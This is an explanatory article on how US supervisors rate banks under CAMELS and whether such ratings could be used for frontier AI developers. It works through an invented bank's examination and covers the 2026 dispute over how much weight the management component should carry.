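# Rating AI Developers the Way Supervisors Rate Banks

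## What a supervisory rating is and why it is proposed for AI developers

A supervisory rating is a grade that a government supervisor gives a firm after examining it, for the supervisor's and the firm's own use. The best-known example is the Uniform Financial Institutions Rating System for American banks, which officials and bankers call CAMELS after the six areas it covers: capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. Examiners, the supervisor's employees who inspect a bank, give each area a component rating from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). They then consider these ratings together and choose an overall grade, the composite rating, which is not an average. The bank learns its grades but may not by law disclose them. During 2026 several academics, executives and commentators proposed that governments oversee the companies building the most capable AI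 models much as they oversee banks, which raises the question of whether a similar rating could work for those companies.

### Rules for every firm, inspection of each one

Regulation, in the narrow sense, means rules that apply to every firm of a kind, such as minimum capital or a limit on loans to insiders. Supervision means the continuing inspection of one particular firm by officials who can tell it to correct the problems they find. *Why Do Supervisors Rate Banking Organizations?* (Bergin and Stiroh, 2021) explains why banking has both. A bank can obey every statute and regulation and still run itself in an unsafe way, so somebody has to judge whether it does. Bergin and Stiroh, both Federal Reserve officials, quote a former colleague, Randal Quarles, who said that it was not enough to "set the rules and walk away like Voltaire's god". He argued that trouble at a bank can spread very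 far, and that the government's safety net, which includes deposit insurance, gives a bank's creditors less reason to watch it themselves.

*The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, treats supervision as a combination of information gathering and discretionary authority. An official needs access to the firm's records to make informed judgments, and the authority to act on them.

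American bank supervisors disagree about how much discretion examiners should have. In *The Case For Strong, Effective Banking Supervision*, Federal Reserve governor Barr (2025) warned of growing pressure to cut examiner coverage and dilute the rating systems. He cited research finding that banks under more oversight are safer and just as profitable as their peers. Michelle Bowman, who succeeded him as the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, holds that examiners had drifted towards subjective or tangential matters, but in *Modernizing Supervision And Regulation* she calls supervision one of the Federal Reserve's most valuable diagnostic tools. Both accept that officials should examine banks one by one, but they disagree about which weaknesses should count.

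### Who examines American banks

Which agencies supervise a US bank depends on its charter, the licence that creates it. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) charters and supervises national banks and federal savings associations. A state agency and a federal one share the supervision of each state-chartered bank. The federal agency is the Federal Reserve, the central bank, if the bank has joined the Federal Reserve System, and otherwise the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which also insures deposits. The Federal Reserve also supervises the holding companies that own banks. Nobody designed this arrangement as a whole. Conti-Brown and Vanatta (2026), in slides on the history of American supervision, list the agencies under the heading "(Dis)organizing Supervision".

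Several bank failures in the early and middle 1970s showed that the agencies differed in how they decided which banks deserved special attention. Congress responded in 1978 by creating the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), which adopted the first version of CAMELS soon afterwards. The council's six voting members come from the Federal Reserve, the FDIC, the OCC, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the National Credit Union Administration and a committee of state supervisors. The council prescribes common standards and makes recommendations, but each agency puts a rating system into effect through its own procedure.

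On 4 December 2026 the FFIEC announced the final text of a revised CAMELS, its first comprehensive update in 30 years, and recommended that its member agencies adopt it (FFIEC, 2026). The revision keeps the basic structure and concentrates the grades on factors that materially affect a bank's financial condition and risk profile. According to Newsroom America's *OCC Comptroller Gould Backs FFIEC Revisions to CAMELS Rating System* (2026), the OCC expects to issue its own proposal shortly, and its examiners will keep using the older system, which dates from 1996, until the OCC adopts a new one. Since 2019 the Federal Reserve has also used a separate system, the large financial institution (LFI) framework, for banking groups with $100 billion or more in assets. It has three grades and no composite, and a revised version took effect in January 2026.

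Examiners visit banks and read their records, and at the largest banks this work is almost continuous. In *شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي بحاجة إلى «رقابة لصيقة»*, an Arabic-language column calling for close supervision of AI companies, Facebook co-founder Chris Hughes writes that the Federal Reserve, the FDIC and the OCC place teams inside banks, where they meet staff and managers, read internal documents and follow daily operations. The teams judge how well the leadership manages risk, as well as checking that the paperwork is complete. Bergin and Stiroh write that the work at a large and complex firm may include reviewing the credit quality of loan files, assessing the filters that catch money laundering, analysing the bank's models of a funding crisis and appraising the ability of its managers. Small, healthy banks are examined less often. State banks that belong to the Federal Reserve System,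 have assets of 3 billion dollars or less and hold a composite rating of 1 or 2 are examined every eighteen months instead of every twelve.

Bank examiners who find a problem have long used a "matter requiring attention", a confidential direction to fix it. A bank that fails to comply may eventually face a formal enforcement action and a fine, according to Zawya's *Wall Street banks push Fed to future-proof supervision overhaul, sources say*. The OCC and FDIC have since narrowed the tool. Under a rule in effect since 2 November 2026, their examiners may issue such a direction for an imprudent practice only if they could reasonably expect it to cause material financial harm to the bank or a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund (National Law Review, *OCC and FDIC Finalize Standards for Unsafe or Unsound Practices and MRAs*, 2026). Violations of banking law also qualify. For lesser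 weaknesses, examiners may record an "observation", which the bank need not act on.

### How a supervisory rating differs from other verdicts on a firm

A credit rating, which also reduces a judgement about a firm to one symbol, looks the most similar to a supervisory rating, but it comes from a private company that works mostly from public information and publishes the result for investors. The firm that wants the rating often pays for it. Before the 2008 crash, according to Scholl's *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, banks paid the agencies to certify packages of loans, and if an analyst thought a package did not merit the top grade, the bank went to a more compliant competitor. A bank cannot hire its examiner this way, but it can change supervisors by changing its charter, so some of the problem remains.

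An audit opinion is narrower than a supervisory rating. The company pays an accounting firm to give its view on whether the company's financial statements present its position fairly. A bank that has made reckless loans and reported them accurately can receive a clean opinion, but an examiner would lower its rating because of the loans.

A certificate shows only whether a firm passed. One current proposal for AI, which Scholl criticises, would have the government license private verification organisations. Developers could choose to be assessed by one of them, and those that obtained certification would gain partial protection from lawsuits. A supervisory rating, by contrast, is compulsory and has several levels. A bank with a composite rating of 3 stays open under closer watch, and the supervisor can respond when a rating worsens from 2 to 3, well before anything has failed.

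Outsiders who compile a public scorecard have to rely largely on what companies publish or volunteer, and they can pressure companies only by embarrassing them. Some supervisory ratings are public too. Under the Community Reinvestment Act, American supervisors must publish their grades of how well banks meet the credit needs of their communities, including poorer neighbourhoods. Grades for safety and soundness stay confidential because, as Bergin and Stiroh explain, examiners see everything and must make subjective judgements, the records contain business secrets, and news of a funding weakness could make that weakness worse.

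### Why supervisors rate banks at all

Supervisors were grading banks before CAMELS existed. By 1926 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York was sorting the 900 state banks it supervised into categories. Bergin and Stiroh trace how officials' stated reasons for grading have changed since then.

The most basic purpose of a rating is to summarise. An examination produces findings of many kinds from many people, and examiners using a common scale must reach an overall view that colleagues can compare with their view of other banks, or of the same bank three years earlier. Bergin and Stiroh call this discipline. They regard ratings as a way to make officials use their unusual power over private companies rigorously and consistently.

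A summary is also easy to communicate, although the intended audience has changed. John Heimann, the Comptroller of the Currency who chaired the FFIEC when it developed CAMELS, spoke of helping Congress and the public assess the financial system as a whole. Uniform grades also let the agencies discuss the same bank with one another. The bank's own managers were hardly considered. Discussing a firm's condition with its management now seems the obvious use, but the official statement of purpose did not include it until the Federal Reserve revised its ratings for holding companies in 2004.

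Heimann's "primary purpose" for the grades was to direct supervisors' attention. Supervisors have too few examiners to watch every bank closely, so the grades were meant to identify those whose weaknesses called for more than the normal degree of concern. Over time the grades also began to trigger consequences, some of them automatic. Congress has repeatedly written ratings into statutes, for example in defining "well managed", a legal status that a banking group needs for certain acquisitions and activities. Bloomberg Law's *US Regulators Propose Reshaping Secret Bank Ratings Process* (2026) reports that the overall grade determines how much scrutiny a bank faces, which activities it can engage in and how much capital it has to hold.

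Bergin and Stiroh distinguish three ways a grade can change what a bank does. It can tell the board which problems the supervisor takes most seriously. It can limit the risk directly, as when a bank that treats consumers badly receives a low grade and is barred from opening new branches, so the bad treatment reaches fewer people. Or it can work as a general incentive, where a low grade brings restrictions unrelated to the fault. A banking group that loses "well managed" status because of poor controls may be barred from an unrelated expansion that it would have carried out well. The general incentive gives managers a strong reason to fix faults throughout the firm, including those nobody has found yet. But it also punishes harmless activity, and it does little for the people hurt by the original fault if the bank decides to accept the penalty.

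The article is an account by insiders, based on statutes and official releases, and it does not measure whether grades make banks behave better. It questions whether the grades can support the consequences attached to them, which have grown since the 1970s. It also cites Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. A bank that cares intensely about its grade and knows how examiners decide it may improve the grade without becoming any safer. The article argues that the judgement of trained examiners and the breadth of what they assess reduce this danger, but it does not say by how much.

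### The proposal for AI developers

Frontier AI developers are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta as examples. These companies publish frontier safety frameworks, which are policies on how they identify, assess and limit severe risks from their models. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes that California and New York law requires developers to publish one. But each developer writes its own framework, and outsiders cannot tell from reading it whether the company follows it.

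An embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside the developer with continuing access to its staff and systems, is meant to close that gap. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), committed the company in September 2026 to admitting such evaluators and cited the supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent. His evaluators would come from third parties such as METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, whereas bank examiners are officials with legal powers. His definition of the evaluators' role does not include grading the developer.

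Others had made the comparison before him. In August 2026, Knowledge at Wharton's *Should AI Companies Be Supervised Like Banks?* presented Wharton professor Peter Conti-Brown's argument that bank-style supervision and stress tests could help manage the risks of AI companies.

No government is known to give AI developers a supervisory rating, though other measures are in place. Mueller (2026), in *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent's AI worries*, reported that a federal executive order had set up a voluntary review process for advanced models. In late September President Trump presented an accord that encourages companies to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, which CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) also describes as voluntary. California has gone further. Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from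 killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that new state laws set standards for verification organisations and create a registry of evaluators, and that a group of experts was to advise in November on whether to require embedded evaluators.

### What would make a rating system worth copying

*Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* argues that supervision is justified only where no other form of regulation can achieve the aim, the aim matters more than the danger of giving officials discretion, and supervision could achieve that aim. It concludes that supervision of frontier AI developers meets all three tests. For ratings, most of the difficulty lies in the third test, which can be divided into five conditions.

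A supervisory rating requires evidence that an examiner can grade. Bank examiners can compare loan files, capital ratios and loss records across firms and over time. If an AI developer's records do not allow such comparisons, a rating from 1 to 5 would only make an examiner's impression look precise.

Different graders also have to give similar grades on similar facts. The FFIEC exists because American agencies failed to do this. A new body rating a handful of AI companies would have few cases to check its grades against.

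The grades must predict harm, and critics of the banking model object most strongly on this point. A Plebe's Site's *Experts Everywhere* (2026), replying to two Wharton professors who had recommended bank supervision as the model for AI, points to the failures of Silvergate, Signature and First Republic, which supervisors did not prevent. Three failures cannot show how well examiners do across thousands of banks, since a fair test would also count the troubled banks that recovered and the sound ones that received bad grades. Still, Silicon Valley Bank had 19 open matters requiring attention when it collapsed, and a Federal Reserve review found that most of them did not focus on the problems that brought it down.

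A supervisory rating needs meaningful consequences. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026), which proposes an early-warning system for AI modelled on financial regulation, notes that discovering a risk is not the same as acting on it. According to two former officials cited by Zawya, the financial crisis showed that banks were mostly ignoring their examiners' non-binding observations, and the Federal Reserve stopped issuing them in 2013, though it has recently resumed. A banking group must also get its supervisor's approval for many kinds of expansion, so a low rating can block a deal. American AI developers do not need ongoing permission of this kind, so a confidential rating without new legal powers behind it would only inform a developer's board.

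Lastly, there has to be a way to correct grades, because some will be wrong when examiners assign them and others will go out of date. Bergin and Stiroh observe that broad automatic penalties are harder to justify when the information in a rating decays quickly and the rating is slow to change, and that a firm that has fixed its problem should be able to expect prompt relief. AI models change within months, so a yearly grade could be out of date for much of the year. GovAI lists arbitrary use of discretion among the objections to supervising AI developers, and a developer that couldn't contest its grade would have good reason to raise that objection.

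## How examiners grade a bank's six CAMELS components

American examiners grade banks by definitions that the FFIEC published in 1996, and will do so until their agencies adopt the revised CAMELS. The definitions describe each grade for each component in words, without numerical cut-offs, so examiners have to judge which description a bank's figures fit.

### The 1979 and 1996 texts

The FFIEC adopted the first version of the rating system on 13 November 1979. It wanted a uniform way to evaluate a bank's "financial condition, compliance with laws and regulations, and overall operating soundness", a phrase FDIC chairman Travis Hill quoted in May 2026. Federal Reserve (1996) lists the five original components as capital, asset quality, management, earnings and liquidity, so bankers called the system CAMEL.

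The FFIEC's *Uniform Financial Institutions Rating System* (1996) added the sixth component, sensitivity to market risk, which covers losses from changes in interest rates, exchange rates and the prices of commodities and shares. The FFIEC also told examiners to consider, in every component, how well managers identify, measure, monitor and control risk. Some commenters objected that examiners already took market risk into account elsewhere. The FFIEC agreed, but replied that a bank with weak earnings and poor liquidity might also be badly exposed to interest rates, and examiners had no place to record that in the five old grades. It also asked the agencies to start telling boards and senior managers their component ratings by January 1997.

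Agencies have sometimes changed how they apply the 1996 text without amending it. For example, the text includes reputation among the risks a bank may face, but the Federal Reserve announced in June 2025 that it would drop reputational risk from its examinations, according to a note on *Uniform Financial Institutions Rating System* (1996), the Federal Reserve letter that adopted the text.

### What the five composite grades mean

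The 1996 text defines the composite ratings roughly as follows.

| Composite | Condition of the bank | Usual component ratings | Supervisor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sound in every respect, with only minor weaknesses | 1 or 2 | Routine |
| 2 | Fundamentally sound; the board is able and willing to correct moderate weaknesses | None worse than 3 | Informal and limited |
| 3 | Moderate to severe weaknesses; less able to withstand a downturn, but failure appears unlikely | None worse than 4 | More than normal supervision, possibly enforcement action |
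| 4 | Serious deficiencies that the board is not resolving; failure is a distinct possibility | No stated limit | Close attention and, in most cases, formal enforcement action |
| 5 | Critically deficient and in need of immediate outside help; failure is highly probable | No stated limit | Constant attention |

The composite rating is usually close to the component ratings, but examiners may give some components more weight than others, depending on the bank, and may consider any other factor that bears significantly on its soundness. The descriptions of neighbouring composite grades also overlap, so a bank with one component rated 3 can fit both composite 2, which allows a 3, and composite 3, which requires concern in "one or more" areas. The agencies compared ratings from 2000 to 2025 and found that composites and components generally moved together, though the strength of the link varied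 significantly over time, according to the FFIEC's proposed revision in the Federal Register (2026).

The FDIC counts banks with a composite of 4 or 5, the two worst grades, as problem banks. Protos' *US banks face $486 billion in unrealized losses* (2026) reports 39 of them among 4,205 insured banks in the third quarter of 2026, a little under 1%. There were 57 a year earlier, according to Invezz's *US bank profits climb in Q3 as loss provisions ease, FDIC says* (2025), and 47 in the second quarter of 2026, then the lowest count in nearly three years, according to S&P Global (2026). Banks were also profitable over this period, so the decline may well reflect better health, but the count depends on examiners' grades, and more lenient grading would also reduce it.

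### From the first request to the meeting with the board

Alder Ford Bank is an invented bank with $800 million in assets, $560 million of them loans. All its figures are made up but plausible for an American bank of its size. The FDIC and a state agency supervise it together. The FDIC's *FIL-23-2026* (2026), a notice about examination guidelines, requires FDIC examiners to coordinate their schedule with the state's.

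Some weeks before the visit, the lead examiner reads the previous examination report and the bank's quarterly financial reports and decides which areas need the most testing, which examiners call scoping. Alder Ford's loans on offices and shops have grown to $250 million, about three times its capital, so she assigns most of her team to the loans. She also asks the bank for documents, including a full list of loans, board minutes, audit reports, written policies and the latest reports on liquidity and interest-rate risk. Such requests can be a burden. From January 2027, the FDIC will tell examiners to avoid asking for information that is readily available elsewhere in its separate examinations of compliance with consumer law, according to the National Law Review's *FDIC Shifts Consumer Compliance Exams Toward Legal Violations and Consumer Harm* (2026).

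The team cannot read every loan file, so it typically picks the largest loans, those behind on payments, those the bank itself has put on a watch list and a sample of recent ones. An examiner reads the borrower's accounts and the valuation of the collateral, then judges whether the borrower can repay. The examiner grades a loan "substandard" if it has a well-defined weakness that could cause a loss, "doubtful" if full repayment is highly improbable, and "loss" if it is essentially worthless. Examiners call loans in any of these categories classified loans. Before settling a hard case, they hear from the bank officer who knows the borrower.

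Meanwhile, other members of the team interview executives, the internal auditor and some of the directors, and compare their answers with the documents. For example, the head of lending may describe a strict limit on office loans when the minutes show that the board waived it four times. Examiners wouldn't learn this from the bank's ratios. Findings from specialist examinations, such as those of the bank's computer systems, can also affect the grades.

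Each specialist then drafts findings and proposes a component rating, and the lead examiner proposes the composite. Under the FDIC's guidelines, examiners disclose these ratings to the bank's managers and board. The ratings are still tentative, because officials in the agency's regional office who did not take part in the visit must check that the evidence supports them and that they are consistent with how the agency treats similar banks. These officials can send a finding back or change a rating. The bank then receives the written report, and examiners may meet the directors to explain it. For a composite of 3 or worse, the FDIC's guidelines also require a formal letter.

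### Capital and asset quality

Capital is the money, mostly from shareholders and past profits, that absorbs a bank's losses before depositors or the insurance fund lose anything. Examiners look at the leverage ratio, which divides the bank's highest-quality capital (called tier 1) by its total assets, and at other ratios that give riskier assets more weight. Alder Ford has $76 million of tier 1 capital and a leverage ratio of 9.5%. To count legally as well capitalised, a bank needs a leverage ratio of at least 5%, among other requirements. As a rough comparison, Wisconsin's 113 state-chartered banks had a capital ratio of 10.64% in September 2026, according to WisBusiness' *DFI* (2026).

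Judging whether 9.5% is enough for this particular bank is harder. Under the FFIEC text, a bank can deserve a 3 for capital even if it exceeds every legal minimum. Examiners consider its problem loans, the strength of its earnings, its dividends, its plans for growth and its ability to raise more money. Alder Ford intends to increase its loans by 15% next year and to pay out half its profit. If its assets grow by the same amount as its loans, the ratio will fall to about 9%. That would probably not worry an examiner who trusted the new loans.

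For asset quality, examiners compare classified loans with the tier 1 capital and allowance available to absorb losses on them. The allowance is the sum a bank has already set aside for bad loans. Alder Ford has $24 million of classified loans against $76 million of capital and a $7 million allowance, a ratio of 29%, up from 14% at the last examination. Examiners also look at loans the bank has written off and loans behind on payments. The usual measure of loans behind on payments, defined in the FDIC's *First Quarter 2026 Quarterly Banking Profile*, covers loans at least 30 days past due and loans on nonaccrual, whose interest the bank no longer counts as income. Alder Ford's rate is 1.2%, not far above the 1.03% at Wisconsin's banks. An outsider could find the 1.2% in the bank's published reports, but not the 29%, which depends on the examiners' reading of the files.

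It also depends on a judgment that could go either way. Alder Ford has lent $9 million to the owner of two office buildings, who has never missed a payment but will lose the tenant of half the space in the spring. The bank's loan officer says the owner has personally guaranteed the loans and is rich enough to cover them. If the examiner accepts this, the loans will be left unclassified and the ratio will be 18%. Examiners have had reason to be wary of such buildings. According to the FDIC, 3.40% of loans on commercial property that the borrower rents out were past due or nonaccrual at banks with more than $250 billion in assets in the first quarter of 2026, against an average of 0.58% before the pandemic. But those figures cover only the largest banks, so they are weak evidence about two buildings in a small town.

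### Management and earnings

For the management component, examiners assess whether the directors and executives can identify, measure, monitor and control the bank's risks and keep it within the law. They consider factors such as board oversight, internal controls, audits, succession planning, pay and whether one person dominates decisions. No ratio measures these directly. At Alder Ford, the annual independent loan review is seven months late, but the directors noticed the delay themselves and hired a reviewer before the examiners arrived. One examiner could call this a minor weakness that the bank is already addressing, which fits a 2, while another could say that practices need improvement, which fits a 3.

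Earnings matter because profits cover losses and build capital. The main measure is return on assets, which is profit divided by total assets. Alder Ford earned $7.2 million after tax, a return of 0.90%. Its pre-tax return is 1.13%, compared with 1.32% for community banks in 2025, according to the FDIC's *Fourth Quarter 2025 Quarterly Banking Profile*. The industry's return on assets for the third quarter of 2026 was 1.28%, according to Shah in *FDIC-Insured Banks' Q3 Earnings Grow Y/Y, Asset Quality Holds Steady*, but this is not a fair comparison because banks with more than $10 billion in assets account for about 86% of the industry's earnings.

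Examiners also ask where the profit came from and whether it will last. The FFIEC text warns against undue reliance on extraordinary gains, and Alder Ford made $800,000 by selling a branch building. Without the sale, its pre-tax return would have been 1.03%. The text allows a 2 for flat or slightly declining earnings if they are adequate to support the bank's operations and capital. Whether Alder Ford's earnings are adequate depends partly on how many of its classified loans turn into losses.

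### Liquidity and sensitivity to market risk

Liquidity is a bank's ability to meet withdrawals and other payments without heavy losses. Alder Ford could quickly raise $110 million, about 14% of its assets, from cash and from bonds it has not pledged as collateral. Its customers hold $170 million in deposits above the insured limit, which they are the most likely to withdraw in a panic. The bank could pay out all of these deposits by also drawing on an unused $90 million credit line with a Federal Home Loan Bank, part of a government-sponsored network that lends to banks.

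To grade liquidity, examiners judge whether a bank's credit line would be available in a crisis, when the lender might want more collateral. They read the bank's contingency plan and ask when it last drew on the line. They also check how much the bank relies on brokered deposits, which come through intermediaries and tend to leave for a better interest rate. Under the FFIEC text, they consider cost as well, since a bank can keep itself liquid by paying too much for funds.

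Sensitivity to market risk at a bank like Alder Ford mostly means sensitivity to interest rates. When rates rise, the bank may have to pay depositors more while its older loans and bonds still earn the old rates. Examiners review simulated shocks, such as an immediate rise of three percentage points. In Alder Ford's own model, that rise would reduce next year's net interest income (interest received minus interest paid) by 6%. It would reduce the economic value of equity (the estimated present value of what the bank owns minus that of what it owes) by 24%.

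The second result depends heavily on how long customers will leave money in accounts that pay little interest. Alder Ford assumes an average of six years in its model. If the average were three years, the loss would be 36%. No one can know the true average in advance, but examiners can look at how depositors behaved the last time rates rose.

When the FFIEC added this component in 1996, it called interest-rate risk an insignificant problem for the industry at the time and did not expect examiners to overemphasise it. The risk was greater by 2026. Protos reports that in the third quarter the yield on ten-year Treasury bonds rose from 4.44% to 5.29%, and banks' unrealised losses on securities, the amount by which their bonds had fallen below cost, reached $486 billion. The number of problem banks still fell that quarter. This is possible because a bank need not take the loss if it can hold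 its bonds until they mature, which depends on its depositors staying. Alder Ford's bonds are worth $10 million less than it paid, a loss equal to 13% of its tier 1 capital. Like most smaller banks, it is allowed to leave that loss out of its regulatory capital, so the loss does not affect its 9.5% leverage ratio.

### How two careful examiners reach 2 and 3

Suppose two examiners, Ortiz and Lund, each lead an examination of Alder Ford and see the same files. Both give capital, earnings and liquidity a 2.

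Ortiz checks the guarantor's finances and finds the loan officer's account convincing. She leaves the office loans unclassified and gives asset quality a 2. She treats the late loan review as a minor weakness and gives management a 2. But she does not believe the six-year assumption about deposits, so she gives sensitivity to market risk a 3. She chooses a composite of 2 because the bank is fundamentally sound and its directors can fix the model.

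Lund doubts that the guarantor could sell enough property in a downturn to cover the loans. He classifies them and gives asset quality a 3 because the ratio of classified loans has doubled to 29%. He gives management a 3 because the bank let its loan review lapse while it was adding the kind of loan that most needed reviewing. He accepts the deposit assumption because customers stayed the last time rates rose, and he gives sensitivity a 2.

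Ortiz's six grades average 2.17 and Lund's average 2.33, so both would round to a composite of 2. Lund nevertheless chooses 3 because he thinks the two weaknesses make each other worse and the planned growth will add to both. The 1996 text permits either conclusion. Neither examiner has misread a number, and Lund is not stricter on everything, since Ortiz graded interest-rate risk more harshly.

A single judgement can also affect several grades. If Lund had required the bank to set aside another $2 million against the office loans, its pre-tax return would have fallen to 0.88%, and he might have lowered the earnings grade too. Commenters complained about this overlap in 1996. The FFIEC acknowledged it but denied that it was double counting, arguing that a high level of classified loans really does affect asset quality, capital and earnings. That is reasonable, but the overlap means that the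 six grades provide less independent evidence than they appear to. Debevoise's *What the FFIEC’s Proposed Revisions to CAMELS Exam Ratings Mean* (2026), a law firm's analysis, suggests that the narrower wording proposed in May 2026 for the five non-management components is partly meant to reduce repeated counting of management problems.

The FFIEC wrote in 1996 that subjectivity and judgement "cannot be eliminated" from ratings. It left comparisons with similar banks out of the definitions so that examiners would not rely too much on statistics to justify a grade. Before adopting the new text, it had examiners try it in 185 examinations, and they found few significant differences from the ratings under the old one. Because the trial compared two texts, it does not show how often two examiners using the same text would agree.

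The agency's reviewers are the main safeguard. They could ask Lund to explain why two 3s outweigh four 2s, or ask Ortiz for evidence of the guarantor's wealth, and they know how colleagues graded similar banks. Either examiner might then change a grade, but the reviewers could also approve either file as it stands. Lund would need a stronger case under the wording proposed in May 2026, because he would have to show either that Alder Ford's financial performance was less than satisfactory, that its inadequate risk management had resulted in material financial risk, or that it was seriously breaking the law.

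## The management component and the dispute over its weight

Lund gave Alder Ford two 3s, and the one for management is harder to check because it isn't based on a ratio. It may also count for more, since the 1996 text includes an instruction for examiners to pay special attention to management when they choose the composite. In May 2026 the FFIEC proposed deleting that instruction and making low management grades harder to give.

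### What the grade covers under the 1996 text

The 1996 text lists twelve factors for examiners to consider when they grade management. The May 2026 proposal would keep eight of them, some in shorter form.

| Factor in the 1996 text | Treatment in the May 2026 proposal |
|---|---|
| Oversight by the board and management | Kept |
| Planning for new risks, activities and products | Kept |
| Adequate internal policies and controls, and whether staff follow them | Narrowed to the effectiveness of controls |
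| Accurate and timely management information | Kept |
| Audits and internal controls | Kept, with recordkeeping added |
| Compliance with laws and regulations | Kept |
| Responsiveness to auditors and supervisors | Dropped |
| Depth of management and succession | Dropped |
| Domination by one person or a small group | Kept |
| Reasonable pay and avoidance of self-dealing | Kept, with conflicts of interest added |
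| Willingness to serve the community's banking needs | Dropped |
| The bank's overall performance and risk profile | Dropped |

The grades depend on adjectives. A bank with a 2 may have minor weaknesses, provided its managers are dealing with them and they are not material to its safety. A 3 means that the board's or management's performance needs improvement, or that risk management is less than satisfactory for the kind of business the bank does. Examiners do not have to show that the weakness has cost the bank anything or is likely to. A 4 means that management is deficient and may need to be replaced.

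*Banking Agencies Propose Major Changes to How Financial Institutions Are Rated* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morgan Lewis, quotes the passage that gives management "special consideration" in the composite rating. The FFIEC explained in 1996 that a bank's risk depends heavily on whether its managers can respond to changing business conditions and to the dangers of new activities. It did not say how much extra weight that meant. A bank with only one component rated 3 can fit either composite 2 or composite 3, so if that component is management, an examiner could cite the phrase to justify the worse rating.

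It is unclear how often the management rating has decided the composite. The FFIEC reported in the Federal Register that the agencies had studied their ratings from 2000 to 2025 and concluded that management had been "the most influential factor", particularly in recent years. The notice contains no percentage and no description of the method. The finding fits the bankers' complaint that examiners overweight management, but it would also appear if examiners tended to choose the composite first and then a management grade to match, or if weak management caused the trouble at most troubled banks. The agencies hold the data that could separate these explanations.

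### What the FFIEC proposed in May 2026

The proposal would remove the sentence on special consideration because the FFIEC thought examiners could read it as making the other five components less important. Examiners could still give some components more weight than others, depending on the bank's financial condition and risk profile. The FFIEC asked commenters whether it should require an additional justification whenever one component largely determines the composite rating.

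The FFIEC would drop three of the factors (responsiveness to auditors and supervisors, management depth and succession, and service to the community) because it wanted the grade to cover only the most material aspects of risk management. It would also drop the bank's overall performance because, it said, the other grades already measure it. Examiners could no longer add factors of their own except in exceptional circumstances or because business practices had changed, and they would have to write down why.

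The largest change is that a weakness in risk management would generally justify a 3 or worse for management only if it resulted in material financial risk to the bank. The exceptions are banks whose financial or regulatory reports are unreliable, banks that have failed to safeguard their assets, and banks in significant breach of law or regulation. The proposal is slightly inconsistent about which grades the exceptions cover. The FFIEC's explanation applies them to grades of "3 or worse", but the proposed definitions include them only under 3 and require material financial risk for a 4 or a 5. An examiner who found a bank's books badly unreliable, but could not yet show material financial risk, would have trouble giving a grade worse than 3.

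Similar limits would apply to findings from specialist examinations, such as those of computer systems or controls against money laundering. Under the current text, these findings often affect the bank's safety rating through the management component, even when they pose no material financial risk. Under the proposal, they would count only if they affected the bank's financial condition, posed a material financial risk or, according to the FFIEC's explanation, reflected significant noncompliance with the law.

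The proposal does not define material financial risk. Campbell (2026), in *Undefined 'material financial risk' in CAMELS rule draws fire*, reported that banks, credit unions and supervisors all told the FFIEC that the ambiguity would cause trouble later, though supervisors would presumably want a different definition from the institutions they rate. If "risk" covers a loss that is only plausible, an examiner could still mark down a fast-growing bank with weak controls and no bad loans. If examiners have to point to something already visible in the bank's figures, they will mark it down much later.

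The OCC and FDIC rule on matters requiring attention, which the OCC (2026) announced in August, similarly puts financial risks ahead of concerns about policies, process and documentation. However, it governs examiners' findings, not the ratings they assign.

### The final text and who applies it

When the FFIEC announced the final text in December, it restated the purpose of the May proposal but gave no details about the management component. It is therefore unclear whether the final text removes the special consideration, whether it restores any of the dropped factors, and whether the agencies defined the threshold or changed its exceptions after the comments. The May wording is evidence of what the agencies wanted, but it may not be the standard that banks now face.

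Each agency still has to adopt the text, and until the OCC does, it will keep grading national banks' management on the 1996 factors. Newsroom America reported that Comptroller Jonathan Gould, who heads the OCC, praised the final revisions, but he did not commit the agency to the FFIEC's exact wording. If the OCC adopts different wording from the other agencies, two similar banks with different charters could receive different management grades for the same weakness, which the uniform system was meant to prevent.

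Even after full adoption, the management component would still matter for "well managed" status, which by statute depends on the management rating as well as the composite. A bank with a composite of 2 and a 3 for management does not qualify, however little weight the examiner gave management in the composite. The FFIEC cannot change that requirement, though the new threshold would make a 3 for management rarer.

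### The case for reducing its weight

Bowman, who chairs the FFIEC and led the revision, and FDIC chairman Travis Hill are the main critics of the old approach within government. Hill (2026) told the Senate in February that the FDIC was working with the other council members to review CAMELS, and he supported the proposal when it came out. In the May announcement from the NCUA, the agency that supervises credit unions, Bowman called the revised framework a decisive shift toward transparency. The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks, makes much the same criticisms. Their argument rests on several premises, some much stronger than others.

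The argument for giving management less weight is that a CAMELS composite should measure how likely a bank is to fail or to cost the insurance fund money, and a bank with ample capital, good loans and reliable funding is unlikely to do either. Bowman made a related point in November 2025 about the Federal Reserve's separate ratings for large banking groups. According to regreport.info's *Controversial rating framework easing ‘well-managed’ score for large BHCs finalized by Fed* (2025), she said that ratings should reflect a firm's overall safety and soundness, and not only isolated deficiencies in one component. Hardly anyone disputes that purpose, but there is disagreement over whether a management weakness is ever isolated in this sense.

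Critics also argue that the grade is subjective. Ortiz and Lund showed this with the late loan review, but subjectivity alone does not justify a lower weight. Grading asset quality also takes judgement, for example about whether an office owner's guarantee is good, and nobody proposes to stop grading it. Critics need to show that examiners disagree about management more than about the other components, or that errors in the management grade do more damage. The special consideration supports the second claim, because it made an error in the management grade more likely to affect the composite.

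The complaint about double counting is more specific. When Lund marked down Alder Ford for letting its loan review lapse, he could count the lapse under asset quality, which covers how well a bank administers its lending. He could count it again under management, and the special consideration given to management let it affect the composite once more. A single missed review could look like a broad pattern of weakness. The narrower wording proposed for the other five components would reduce this overlap, but Lund could still count the lapse twice. Examiners would still look at lending practices and risk monitoring under asset quality, and at controls and monitoring under management.

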